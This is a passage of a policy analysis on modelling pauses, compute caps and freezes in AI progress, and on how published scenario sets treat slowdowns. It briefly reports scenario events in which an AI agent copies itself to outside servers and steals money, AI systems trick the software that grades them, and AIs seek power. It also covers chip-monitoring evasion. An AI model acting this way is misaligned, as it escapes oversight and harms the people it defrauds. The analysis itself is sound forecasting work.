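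If total compute instead grows 2.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's 2025 figure for OpenAI, the lag in research compute is about 22 months. The same cap therefore causes a longer lag when compute grows more slowly. The delay in capabilities could differ from either lag, since human researchers and existing algorithms remain available.

Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on labour and research compute, gives a rough estimate of the immediate effect. If the cap leaves research labour unchanged, software progress falls to about 52 percent of its previous speed. If labour falls in proportion to compute, progress falls to 23 percent. Human staff would remain, so the result should be between these figures.

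According to Lifland and colleagues, most of the delay from a constant cap comes at fairly low capability levels. They would prefer it to come later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. They model a stricter rule that requires companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. They assume that the safety research helps capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly, so the effective maximum is 10 percent.

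A rule that lets companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old would allow faster progress than those compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. elifland and romeo find compute caps about as good as such waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two to get both an immediate and a long-term slowdown.

Whether a requirement to do more safety research delays capabilities depends on where the company gets the compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes compute taken from capability research, which delays capability milestones, from compute taken from customers, which does not. A planner who reads that a company must spend a quarter of its compute on safety therefore needs to know what the company will cut before inferring a slowdown.

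Delays are also easier to forecast under caps than under limits on risk. Gan points out that a rule that fixes compute shares fixes the dates of development and lets the level of risk vary. Under a ceiling on risk, the dates vary instead, because a laboratory has to wait until its safety research is good enough. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that puts all its compute into safety research needs at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough, or about 34 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a planner could not reliably date progress under a risk ceiling.

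### Investment, staff and compliance

The worked examples and Gan's model assume that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to AI research. A long pause could make that assumption false by discouraging investors. wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause for this reason in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on rising investment and Moore's law, and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would probably end that momentum and cause an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

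This would give the index a fourth recovery path. Suppose algorithm research continues during a year-long pause, bringing the index to 157, but training compute then grows only 1.4-fold a year, the rate *Slowdown After 2028* projects once funding levels off. If algorithms still add 7 points a year, the index rises by 8.7 points a year. Three years after the pause, it would be about 1.6 years behind its original path, compared with half a year if investment had recovered. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the index would be about 2.8 years behind and falling further behind each year.

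Whether investors would leave depends partly on what companies can still sell. A cap that moves chips from research to serving customers would protect revenue, at least while customers want existing models, and could increase it. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to change plans for data centres that take years to build. wolajacy's argument is more plausible for a long pause with no end date, especially if investors have been paying mainly for the prospect of much better models.

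Staff could have a similar effect. AI Impacts suggests that progress helps laboratories recruit and keep researchers. A company that loses its best people during a pause would resume more slowly, even with plenty of chips. The jump in the worked example requires developers to keep both their researchers and their chips.

The estimated delays from waiting periods and caps apply only if companies follow the rules. Companies could evade the rules by disguising capability research as safety work or moving it to a developer that the rules do not cover, which would shorten the delays.

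### When public scores and internal capability diverge

A deployment freeze can make progress appear to stop when it has not, because public indices mostly cover models that outsiders can test. If every developer stopped releasing models for nine months but kept training them, a public index at 150 would stay there, while the best internal model would reach 160.5 at the usual rate of 14 points a year. When the freeze ended, the index would jump by 10.5 points, and someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that nine months of progress had happened at once.

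AI Impacts notes that a freeze on deployment alone still lets developers learn how to build more powerful models, to the extent that they learn from training models rather than deploying them. The freeze deprives them of revenue and user data, which could slow them down if it lasted. It also gives society less experience with the models it will eventually have to deal with.

A waiting period that applies only inside companies can reverse the gap between internal and public models, because developers could sell a new model to the public before they were allowed to use it for their own AI research. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage, since society would encounter new capabilities before they had accelerated the next round of development. With a nine-month lag and the usual rate of progress, the public would be using models 10.5 points ahead of the ones developers used for AI research.

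During a training pause, public scores can keep rising for a while, because developers still have finished models to release and can improve them with further training if the rules allow. The effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay, for example, may not appear in public scores until the new model would otherwise have come out. The company is also holding back new frontier models from general release, so a flat score for its public models in early 2027 could result from either restriction. To tell which, a planner would need the dates of training runs and test results for unreleased models, such as those METR saw at Anthropic.

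## How published scenarios allow for slowdowns and stops

Most planners will test their plans against each scenario in a published set rather than model a pause themselves. The main sets all allow for slower progress, but they differ widely in how they treat deliberate stops. The UK government leaves out its own possible interventions, a European think tank makes an international treaty one of its main variables, and the AI Futures Project recommends a pause of about five years.

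### Slow progress as a separate scenario

The OECD sorts its scenarios to 2030 into four classes, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, draws on these classes and lists shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown or plateau. Because stalls have their own class, planners can test a plan against one without deciding what caused it. The cause still affects how soon progress could resume, which could be quickly after a power shortage but not after researchers run out of ideas.

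The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK policymakers, includes no scenario in which AI progress stops completely. The office scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Even the lowest capability score represents AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

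| Scenario | What happens to AI progress |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the limits of current designs and a shortage of specialised data |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts supply chains and limits compute |
| Augmented Growth | Continues, and AI matches an average person on most cognitive tasks by 2030 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues, and AI reaches the same level from 2029 |
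| Take-Off | Accelerates, and AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but very different effects. In Slow Burn, businesses give AI little autonomy, and job losses stay within a few kinds of work. In Open Frontier, cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, firms lay off junior staff, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Planners can therefore infer little from a slowdown at the frontier about how much disruption to expect elsewhere. The office also expects companies to keep finding new uses for existing AI even if progress slows significantly.

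Anyone who treats the two scenarios of continued progress as an extension of the recent trend is probably planning for slower progress than the trend implies. In both scenarios, AI completes tasks that take people a month or longer in fields such as software, but only by 2029 or 2030. At its recent growth rate, METR's time horizon would reach a working month around November 2027, though only at 50 percent reliability, whereas in the scenarios errors are rare.

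*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI, while Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff have faster progress in which AI speeds up AI research. The centre's *The future of AI* gives each scenario two endings.

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them. The leading company, FrontierAI, then gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and an "AI winter" follows. In the other, the run succeeds and progress resumes with a jump. How long the stall lasts therefore depends on a single training run, whose result nobody in the story can predict.

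Plateau's dates have already proved wrong. The scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, but Epoch AI's capability index was still rising steadily that November. The scenario is still useful for thinking about a later stall, especially because it includes investors' reaction.

Big AI has an ending in which progress slows because of business priorities, without a technical limit or a pause. Five dominant American companies focus on products and keeping customers instead of building more capable models. Their demand for very large training runs falls, and compute grows more slowly than before. A planner who watches only for laws and shortages would miss this slowdown.

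### Government action left out by design

The Government Office for Science excludes any policy intervention by the UK government from its scenarios. This makes them better for testing policies, because a ministry can add a proposed rule to each scenario and compare the result with the original.

Other governments do intervene. In Open Frontier, export controls help limit the supply of compute, and in Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents. But neither of the two slowdowns comes from a decision to slow AI. The export controls are part of a rivalry between states, and the safety standards do not prevent rapid progress.

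Public hostility to AI could lead to such a decision. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, which deters some organisations from using it, but the scenario does not include a ban. The office acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention, but it treats government intervention as out of scope.

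A UK planner who worries about a domestic freeze therefore has to add one. Slow Burn is a poor substitute because its developers are short of chips and data, whereas developers under a training pause might be accumulating both. The office says the real future could move from one scenario into another, so a planner could start in Transformation Economy, impose a freeze in 2028 and work out the consequences.

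### A treaty as one of nine variables

The Centre for Future Generations designed its method to allow for a stop in AI progress. It listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, then kept nine that were relevant to decisions and as independent of each other as possible. It treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. Its researchers removed combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

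One of the nine variables is whether there is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. The agreement must restrict the development of AI models above some threshold of compute, risk or capability. None of the pauses and freezes of 2026 would meet this definition, and neither would a treaty between the United States and China alone. The variable is also yes-or-no, so whoever writes the storyline decides how long a restriction lasts and how it ends.

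The researchers considered smaller stops but classed them as possible causes of other changes. One is a public backlash in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely. Another is a leading company crossing a danger threshold at which its own safety policy calls for a pause, though they were unsure whether the company would find a way to continue anyway.

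Their doubt was reasonable, since Anthropic later dropped its commitment of this kind. But a method that includes voluntary pauses only when a safety policy causes them would probably have missed most of the training pauses in 2026.

### Pauses within the storylines

In the think tank's scenarios, governments consider a pause mainly on the fast path, where AI becomes dangerous sooner. In Diplomacy, a FrontierAI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers in late 2027 and gets about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from crypto wallets. The US president asks American companies to pause deployments. After an international summit, work on more capable models resumes by mid-2028.

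In February 2029 another developer announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The two leaders fear falling behind, so they allow internal development to continue and restrict only the public release of more capable models.

The two endings offer different ways out of this deployment freeze. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that lets licensed companies develop models up to a capability threshold. The members review the threshold every year and first raise it in September 2032. Under such a treaty, capability would rise in steps, and planners could know the date of each decision in advance.

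In Unstable Pause, companies' internal models keep improving, but the public cannot use them and outside safety researchers cannot study them, so progress on safety lags. By July 2031, FrontierAI has models with the research intuition of specialist scientists and enough compute to run tens of thousands of copies at about 50 times human speed. The United States approves a twelve-month trial in secure data centres, and China does the same within days. Anyone following only public models would have seen little progress for more than two years and badly underestimated the most advanced models.

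In Arms Race, China proposes in July 2028 that it and the United States pause military AI development. The United States refuses because neither country could verify that the other had stopped. In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later, and the war disrupts chip supplies, so compute growth slows even though the proposal failed.

Compared with events so far, Diplomacy put its first major incident too late and made the political response too strong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than a year before the date of Nova's fictional escape, and no government responded by asking all developers to stop.

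Verification is the main obstacle to a pause in both Arms Race and Unstable Pause. In Unstable Pause, officials worry that someone could remove or bypass monitoring devices on chips, or secretly make chips without them. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about verification. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with group member Daniel Kokotajlo, report an estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new centre. The group also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects.

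The devices' low cost is a reason to build them soon, but they may still be vulnerable to tampering. Scenario writers who expect inspectors to catch most cheating will find a long pause plausible, while others will tend to describe a pause as a temporary truce.

### From a slowdown ending to a slowdown plan

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treat a slowdown as a choice at the point where the story splits into two endings. They wrote the scenario in stages until they reached the first ending, "race", then wrote a more hopeful one, "slowdown", from roughly the same premises. They aimed to predict accurately and considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Even in the slowdown ending, superintelligence is still developed and power is left irreversibly concentrated.

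The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, makes a much longer slowdown the main story. The group recommends the agreement at the centre of the scenario, but intends the effects it describes as predictions. The scenario is therefore a kind of forecast, conditional on governments following the plan.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
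| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without government action |
| About 2035 | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and countries pause further gains in capability |
| 2040 | Developers create superintelligence |

*AI 2040*, the post in which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario, gives the counterfactual date as 2030. The delay is therefore ten years, but only about half of it is a pause, because countries let AI improve at a controlled rate before 2035. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned to make AI safe, so 2040 is not a fixed end date.

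The timetable may already be too slow. The group's newer conditional forecast puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, an agreement in 2029 would come about two years too late to prevent it. A planner can still use the scenario's sequence of events, but should check its dates against newer forecasts before reusing them.

Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. That estimate leaves out other kinds of slowdown, such as one by a company or a single country. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group thinks it should recommend what would be good even if its audience will probably not listen. The scenario can therefore serve its purpose despite its low probability, but that probability is a reason not to use it as the central case.

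The group also wrote that it did not expect the winner of the race to slow down unilaterally to reduce existential risk. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a counterexample, but Lifland estimates that its effect is very small, so the group's broader expectation could still be right.

Scenario writers also have to decide what happens if an agreement collapses. Kokotajlo expects that developers could then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the agreement, so a renewed race would go much faster. If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases a hundredfold in about 40 months, well within a five-year pause.

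The group's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, under which countries would respond to a breakdown of the agreement by destroying the data centres built since it was made. This would remove much of the overhang in chips but not the overhang in ideas. The plan requires companies to publish their AI research, so after a collapse many more developers would know how to build frontier models. The danger would depend on how much compute survived.

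*AI 2040* also compares its main plan with four alternatives. One is a near-total pause of unspecified length with a ban on AI research, under which progress would continue at up to a tenth of its previous speed. Some research would probably continue even under strict laws, although planners often imagine a freeze as a complete stop in progress.

### Limits on growth in the models

Some scenario writers also include numerical estimates. The Centre for Future Generations estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run. It gives every scenario a starting growth rate and a factor by which that rate declines each year, then adjusts the result for major events.

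| Scenario | Starting growth a year | Yearly decay factor | Adjustment in one or both endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5-fold | 0.7 | Faster growth in 2029, to build defences against AI cyberattacks |
| Big AI | 3-fold | 0.8 | Slower growth as companies turn to products |
| Diplomacy | 3.25-fold | 0.85 | Much slower growth after an incident in 2028 |
| Arms Race | 3.25-fold | 0.875 | Slower growth after the invasion of Taiwan |
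| Takeoff | 3.5-fold | 0.9 | Faster growth in 2031 and 2032, as AI systems seek power |

The decay factors represent expected shortages of electricity, chips and data, and communication delays between chips in very large clusters. These factors matter more than the starting rates. If each year's growth factor is the previous year's multiplied by the decay factor, the biggest training run would grow about 180-fold over five years in Takeoff but less than threefold in Plateau, before any adjustment for events.

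The researchers also use an upper bound of 10²⁹ operations for a single training run by 2030, based on an Epoch AI analysis of power, chip production and data. The limit is soft because Epoch AI's figure covers models trained from scratch, and a developer could exceed it by continuing to train an existing model. The researchers also allow exceptions for events such as a large government project.

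Their second measure is a score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks, where 1 represents a strong human solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and they expect the test to stop being informative before scores reach about 1.7. They add roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in gradual scenarios, 0.2 to 0.25 in fast ones, and almost nothing in a year with a major warning incident. A pause therefore appears as a flat stretch of the curve, and the writers choose its length.

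The researchers describe these numbers as illustrations and say that comparing scenarios is more useful than relying on any single value. They also warn that compute and capability do not rise at the same rate. The numbers show what each scenario assumes, but they are not independent evidence that a slowdown would be so large. In an economic model such as GATE, by contrast, spending can fall without a modeller choosing the year.

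In *AI 2040*, governments use tradable permits for compute to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. They also restrict the production of robots and chips to fourfold growth a year, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. These limits are policies within the story, unlike the decay factors and the upper bound, which are the modellers' assumptions.

The growth cap in *AI 2040* is also extremely high. Rodriguez and Cox report that GDP in the scenario is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. The group calls this a slowdown because it expects even faster growth otherwise. A finance ministry that took "growth cap" to mean modest growth would prepare for almost the opposite of what the scenario describes.

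### Conditional questions and early warnings

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Large language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review finds that trends in compute, investment and scaling laws have real predictive value, but it does not recommend relying on extrapolation alone. It calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities and is updated much more often than once a year.

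Sarma and colleagues consider forecasting methods immature. Forecasters have few past predictions of advanced AI to check themselves against, and developers' models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks. Nobody has independently validated some of the most influential models of AI progress. Experts often reach very different conclusions even from the same data and definitions.

Forecasts can also jump without a jump in the technology. Between two surveys conducted a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Defining or describing the milestone differently can shift answers by as much. If a planner builds slow, medium and fast scenarios from the spread of expert forecasts, the scenarios may therefore reflect disagreement about definitions instead of the range of possible futures.

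The review recommends asking how a forecast would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic conditions. This approach works well for pauses. A government learns little about what to do from a 20 percent chance of some AI milestone by 2028, but two estimates, one with an international pause and one without, would indicate what the pause could achieve. The published scenario sets mostly leave readers to make these estimates. The UK office considers likelihoods out of scope, and the Centre for Future Generations deliberately assigned none.

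Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning with defence planning for a conflict over Taiwan, which officials prepare for even if they think it unlikely. An industry-wide pause also deserves planning, whatever its probability, because it would have large consequences for chip makers, investors and businesses that depend on AI.

They also recommend choosing in advance which events should trigger a review of a plan. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both would indicate faster progress than expected. A planner concerned about a stop would need additional triggers, such as a leading developer postponing a training run, governments opening talks on a slowdown, or several laboratories cancelling chip orders.

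### Comparison of the scenarios

| Source | How a slowdown or stop enters | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Stalled and slower progress are two of four classes | Bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or energy |
| Government Office for Science | Progress slows in two of five scenarios; UK intervention is excluded | Limits on compute, data and current designs, or conflict that disrupts supply |
| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau | A scenario of its own | Shortage of data, weak training methods and falling investment |
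| Centre for Future Generations, Diplomacy | A choice by governments, with two outcomes | A rogue AI incident, then an agreement to limit releases |
| Centre for Future Generations, Arms Race | A proposed pause that fails | The United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | One of two endings | A choice to slow down instead of racing |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | The recommended plan | A US–China agreement in 2029, then a pause from about 2035 to 2040 |

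## What a lower growth rate or a growth cap captures and misses

Writers of conservative scenarios usually allow for a stop in AI progress by lowering the growth rate for the whole period or by setting a growth cap, a maximum rate for any year. Both methods lower the projected curve, but progress along it still never stops. Whether that matters depends on the decision the scenario is for.

### A freeze averaged over three years

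Suppose a capability index gains 14 points a year, and a planner looking three years ahead cares about a gain of 40 points, perhaps because models at that level could do something dangerous or very profitable. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance of a freeze, in which frontier progress stops for one year and then resumes at its old rate without catching up. The 30 percent is illustrative, though it falls within the range suggested by the lack of any industry-wide pause since 2023.

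Without a freeze, the index gains 42 points in three years and passes the threshold after about 2.9 years. With a freeze, it gains 28 points in three years and passes the threshold after about 3.9 years. If the chance of a freeze is 30%, the expected three-year gain is 0.7 × 42 + 0.3 × 28, or 37.8 points. Steady growth of 12.6 points a year gives the same three-year gain.

On the smooth line, the index is 2.2 points short of the threshold after three years and reaches it two months later. The planner would conclude that the index will not reach the threshold within those three years, although it has a 70 percent chance of doing so. The line also ends at a value that cannot occur, since the index gains either 42 points or 28.

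The smooth line can also make the planner too confident that a threshold will be crossed by a given date. If the threshold were 35 points, the line would cross it after about 2.8 years, and the planner would overlook the 30 percent chance that a freeze delays the crossing beyond the third year.

### What a cap removes

Now suppose that progress might also speed up, so that the 70 percent chance of no freeze divides into two cases.

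| Case | Probability | Gain in three years | Time to gain 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year freeze | 30% | 28 | 3.9 years |
| Trend | 50% | 42 | 2.9 years |
| Double speed | 20% | 84 | 1.4 years |

The expected gain rises to 46.2 points. If the modeller caps growth at the trend rate of 14 points a year, the fast case gains 42 points instead of 84, and the expected gain falls back to 37.8. The cap produces this cautious-looking figure only by removing the fast case. It has no effect on the freeze, because a path with no growth is already below any cap. A modeller who used the cap but left out the freeze would get an expected gain of 42 points whether the chance of a freeze was 3 percent or 60 percent.

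The cap also moves the earliest possible date for passing the threshold to 34 months away, though the chance of passing it within three years stays at 70 percent. Without the cap, there is a 20 percent chance of passing the threshold in about 17 months. A safety team that relied on the capped scenario would think it had at least twice as long as it might have.

### When a single line is good enough

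A lower growth rate and a growth cap are both simple, transparent assumptions. Readers can change one number and compare the result with another scenario, without anyone having to guess how a government will behave. A cap also stops a hyperbolic curve from reaching infinity on a finite date, which would make the rest of the scenario meaningless.

A single line also works when costs rise in proportion to capability. If each point on the index costs a company $1 million in retraining, the expected cost is $37.8 million whether the company plans with the smooth line or with separate cases. If the company instead pays a yearly cost in proportion to the points gained so far, the timing of a freeze makes a modest difference. The smooth line gives the right expected total if any freeze would come in the second year, but its total is about 8 percent too high if the freeze would come in the first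 year and 7 percent too low if it would come in the third.

A lower rate can also reasonably represent many short interruptions. Suppose developers have a 10 percent chance of losing each of the 36 months, independently of the others. The expected loss is 3.6 months, the same as from a 30 percent chance of losing a year, so the average rate is again 12.6 points a year. But the chance of gaining 40 points within three years is now only 11 percent, so a planner who used the smooth line to predict a gain of less than 40 points would usually be right.

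A lower growth rate also fits deliberate pacing of the kind Amodei proposes, because the trend's slope would fall if every developer took part.

Research on economic forecasting also gives some support to simple models. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that leaving out relevant variables makes forecasts less precise but need not bias them, as long as the averages in the data stay the same. For example, the measured trend already includes the slowdown from routine safety testing, so a planner doesn't have to model it separately. Forecasts fail systematically when an average shifts. A freeze is such a shift, because it cuts average growth from 14 points a year to zero.

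### Thresholds and deadlines

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $10 million and takes almost three years to build. If the index gains 40 points within three years and the safeguards are missing, the damage is $100 million. On the smooth line, the index does not gain 40 points in time, so the safeguards look like a waste of money. When the cases are considered separately, going without the safeguards costs $70 million on average.

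Deadlines cause the same difficulty. A regulator whose new law takes effect in three years needs to know whether a capability will arrive before then, and can't tell that from an average gain.

Climate economists have compared the two approaches directly. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, started from a standard model in which damage rises steadily with temperature. In that model, the best carbon tax in 2005 was about $37 per tonne of carbon. They then added a yearly chance, 0.25 percent for each degree of warming, of passing a climate tipping point that would gradually reduce world output by 10 percent over 50 years. Adding this risk raised the best initial tax by about half, to $56.

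Other researchers had tried to represent tipping points by making the smooth damage curve steeper. When Lontzek and colleagues did this, the best tax grew faster over time. The extra tax that a random tipping point justified grew only about half as fast as the original tax, so more of the effort belonged near the start. A modeller who used the steeper curve would therefore have recommended the wrong timing. Their tipping point is irreversible, unlike most freezes, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI. But an AI planner can also match the average effect of a sudden event and still prepare too late for it.

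### Commitments that are hard to undo

Suppose an investor can build a data centre now for $85 million. It will bring in $100 million if the index gains 40 points within three years and $40 million if a freeze prevents that. Expected revenue is $82 million, so the project loses $3 million on average.

The investor might instead pay $10 million now for land and a power connection, then $80 million for the building once it is clear whether a freeze is coming. This costs $5 million more, but the investor can abandon the project if a freeze comes. The investor makes $10 million if there is no freeze (a 70 percent chance) and loses $10 million if there is one (a 30 percent chance), for an average profit of $4 million. If the forecast were a single smooth line, the investor would have nothing to learn by waiting, so building in stages would look like a waste of $5 million.

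Uncertainty about policy can make firms invest later or sooner, depending on the form it takes. Earlier research had found that uncertainty about prices, which fluctuate constantly, leads firms to delay irreversible investments. But tax rates tend to stay the same for many years and then change in large jumps. When Hassett and Metcalf (1994) modelled tax changes this way in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, uncertainty led firms to invest sooner.

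Stokey (2016) found that firms wait to invest when they know a tax change is coming but not what the new policy will be. They wait even if the date of the change is random, unless the chance of it coming soon is too small. By analogy, an AI investor who expects a government to decide on a freeze within months has a good reason to wait, while one who faces a small chance of a freeze every year may not. A lower growth rate could represent either situation, so it would not help an investor decide whether to wait.

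### What counts as conservative

The safety planner and the investor in these examples face the same 70 percent chance of passing the threshold. The planner should build the safeguards, which are worthwhile if that chance is above 10 percent. The investor should wait, because building the data centre at once is worthwhile only if the chance is above 75 percent. Sarma and colleagues also point out that two people who accept identical forecasts may reasonably choose different actions.

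An assumption is conservative if it protects the planner from the worse mistake. The conservative assumption is slow progress for an investor and fast progress for a safety planner, so a capped scenario leaves out the case that most needs the safety planner's attention.

| Planner | More expensive mistake | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre investor | Building before there is demand | Slow progress or a long freeze |
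| Safety planner | Having no safeguards when a dangerous capability arrives | Fast progress without a freeze |
| Business that relies on one AI model | Losing access without a replacement | A sudden deployment freeze |
| Electricity company | Either a power shortage or an unused power station | None, so it should test fast and slow progress |

A cautious assumption about AI capability is not enough if the scenario is optimistic about something else. In Gan's model, a regulator promises to limit both the risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 57 percent of the central estimate. The cautious assumption is the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out. A scenario with slow AI progress and highly productive safety research could leave the regulator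 badly prepared.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building evaluation capacity too early does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous capability. But they also give reasons not to plan for fast progress everywhere. Premature regulation could favour large companies, hold back open-source development and restrict defensive uses of AI. The argument that one mistake is worse than the other can also justify almost any precaution if taken far enough.

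Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for measurable job losses before expanding support for workers, but must start setting up the benefit and retraining systems earlier because this takes years. A labour ministry could therefore use the trend to decide how much support to provide and the fast case to decide when the systems must be ready.

They also warn that forecasts can influence events, and that pessimistic ones may cause complacency. A scenario labelled "conservative" might reassure a safety planner for whom it is optimistic, so "slow progress" would be a clearer label.

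### Separate branches

The simplest alternative to a single line is to keep the freeze, trend and fast cases as separate branches, each with its own probability, and to test a decision in all of them. A range of outcomes, such as a gain of 28 to 84 points on the index, is less useful because a planner can't tell from it whether the low figure comes from a law, a chip shortage or a failed training method.

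Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, makes this criticism of energy scenarios and proposes four separate sets of simulations:

- A single large shock hits the system in one period. For AI, this could be a one-year freeze.
- A different set of conditions applies throughout, such as a world in which governments pace AI development from the start.
- The analyst varies how factors affect each other, for instance how easily AI labour can replace computing power.
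- Only ordinary random disturbances occur, such as variation in release dates. These runs provide a baseline for the others.

Ross warns that the share of simulations with a given result is not the probability of that result in the real world. Planners still have to judge how likely a freeze is.

Analysts who cannot agree on probabilities can look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They run the plan under many combinations of assumptions and identify those in which it does worse than the alternatives. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies this approach, which is part of a method called Robust Decision-Making, to policies for reducing stress in Copenhagen.

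Suppose the safeguards in the earlier example will be ready in two and a half years. They will be late only if the index gains more than 16 points a year. At double speed, they will be late unless a freeze of at least 13 months occurs before the index reaches the threshold. Planners can then discuss whether growth above 16 points a year is plausible, and whether they could finish the safeguards sooner, without first agreeing on how likely a freeze is.

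*A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (2023) also uses no probabilities. Planners choose a first step they can recover from later and a response for each scenario. For example, they might buy land before committing to a data centre.

### A yearly hazard of a freeze

A branch with a one-year freeze fixes its length in advance and ignores when it starts. A hazard model allows both to vary. If freezes begin at an average rate of λ a year, then

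chance of a freeze within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Gan uses the same formula to convert a monthly hazard rate for catastrophe into a probability. A 30 percent chance of a freeze over three years implies a λ of about 0.119 per year, or about an 11 percent chance each year.

Let A be the number of years of progress needed to reach the threshold and H the number of years in the plan. If there is at most one freeze and no catching up afterwards,

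chance of reaching the threshold = e^(−λA) + (1 − e^(−λA)) × F(H − A)

where F(x) is the probability that a freeze lasts no longer than x years. The first part covers the case in which no freeze begins in time. The rest covers a freeze that is short enough not to matter. In the example, A is 2.86 years and H is 3, so there are about seven weeks to spare. The result depends heavily on how long freezes last.

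| Length of a freeze | Average length | Chance of gaining 40 points in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Always one year | 12 months | 71% |
| Equally likely to end in any month, however long it has lasted | 12 months | 75% |
| Six weeks (60%), one year (30%) or five years (10%) | About 10 months | 88% |

In the last row, where freeze lengths vary, most freezes are too short to keep the index from reaching the threshold, but the rare five-year freezes account for more than half of the expected time lost. Such a wide range of lengths is plausible, since companies have paused for weeks and the proposal that Axios reported in July 2026 would delay superintelligence until 2040.

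A freeze might also pass through stages, such as an emergency stop, negotiations and a gradual reopening. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) models the aftermath of a climate tipping point as a series of stages, each with a random length. Stages make very long freezes less likely, because several stages would have to run long. If a freeze averages one year, the chance that it lasts more than two years is 14 percent with a single stage and 4 percent with four stages of equal average length.

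### How much detail the model can support

Economists use similar models for recessions. The simplest version in Hamilton's *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016) has two states, expansion and recession, each with its own average growth rate and a fixed chance of switching to the other. American expansions have continued into the next quarter about 95 percent of the time, which implies an average length of five years.

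Hamilton advises keeping such models simple when there are few events to learn from. The United States had only 11 recessions between the Second World War and his survey, and researchers can learn how the economy behaves in a recession only from data on recessions. There has been no industry-wide AI freeze, so a more elaborate model would only add more guesses.

Planners may still want to consider that faster progress could make a freeze more likely. Gan separates dangers that build up with time from dangers that come with each gain in capability, and a planner can divide the causes of freezes in the same way. If freezes result from elections or court cases unrelated to capability, the chance that one begins before the index reaches the threshold is 29 percent at the trend rate and 16 percent at double speed. If they result from accidents with newly capable models, the chance is 29 percent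 at either speed, because the index has to rise by the same amount.

In the accident version, the chance of a freeze within the three years also rises from 30 to 51 percent at double speed. A cap would then hide two related possibilities, that AI progresses very quickly and that governments respond by stopping it.

### A rule for recovery

A freeze model also needs a rule for what happens afterwards, since developers may recover some of the lost progress. The simple version has a 30 percent chance of a one-year freeze, which removes 14 points of progress. If developers recover a share c of those points by the end of the third year, the index gains 28 + 14c points in the freeze case.

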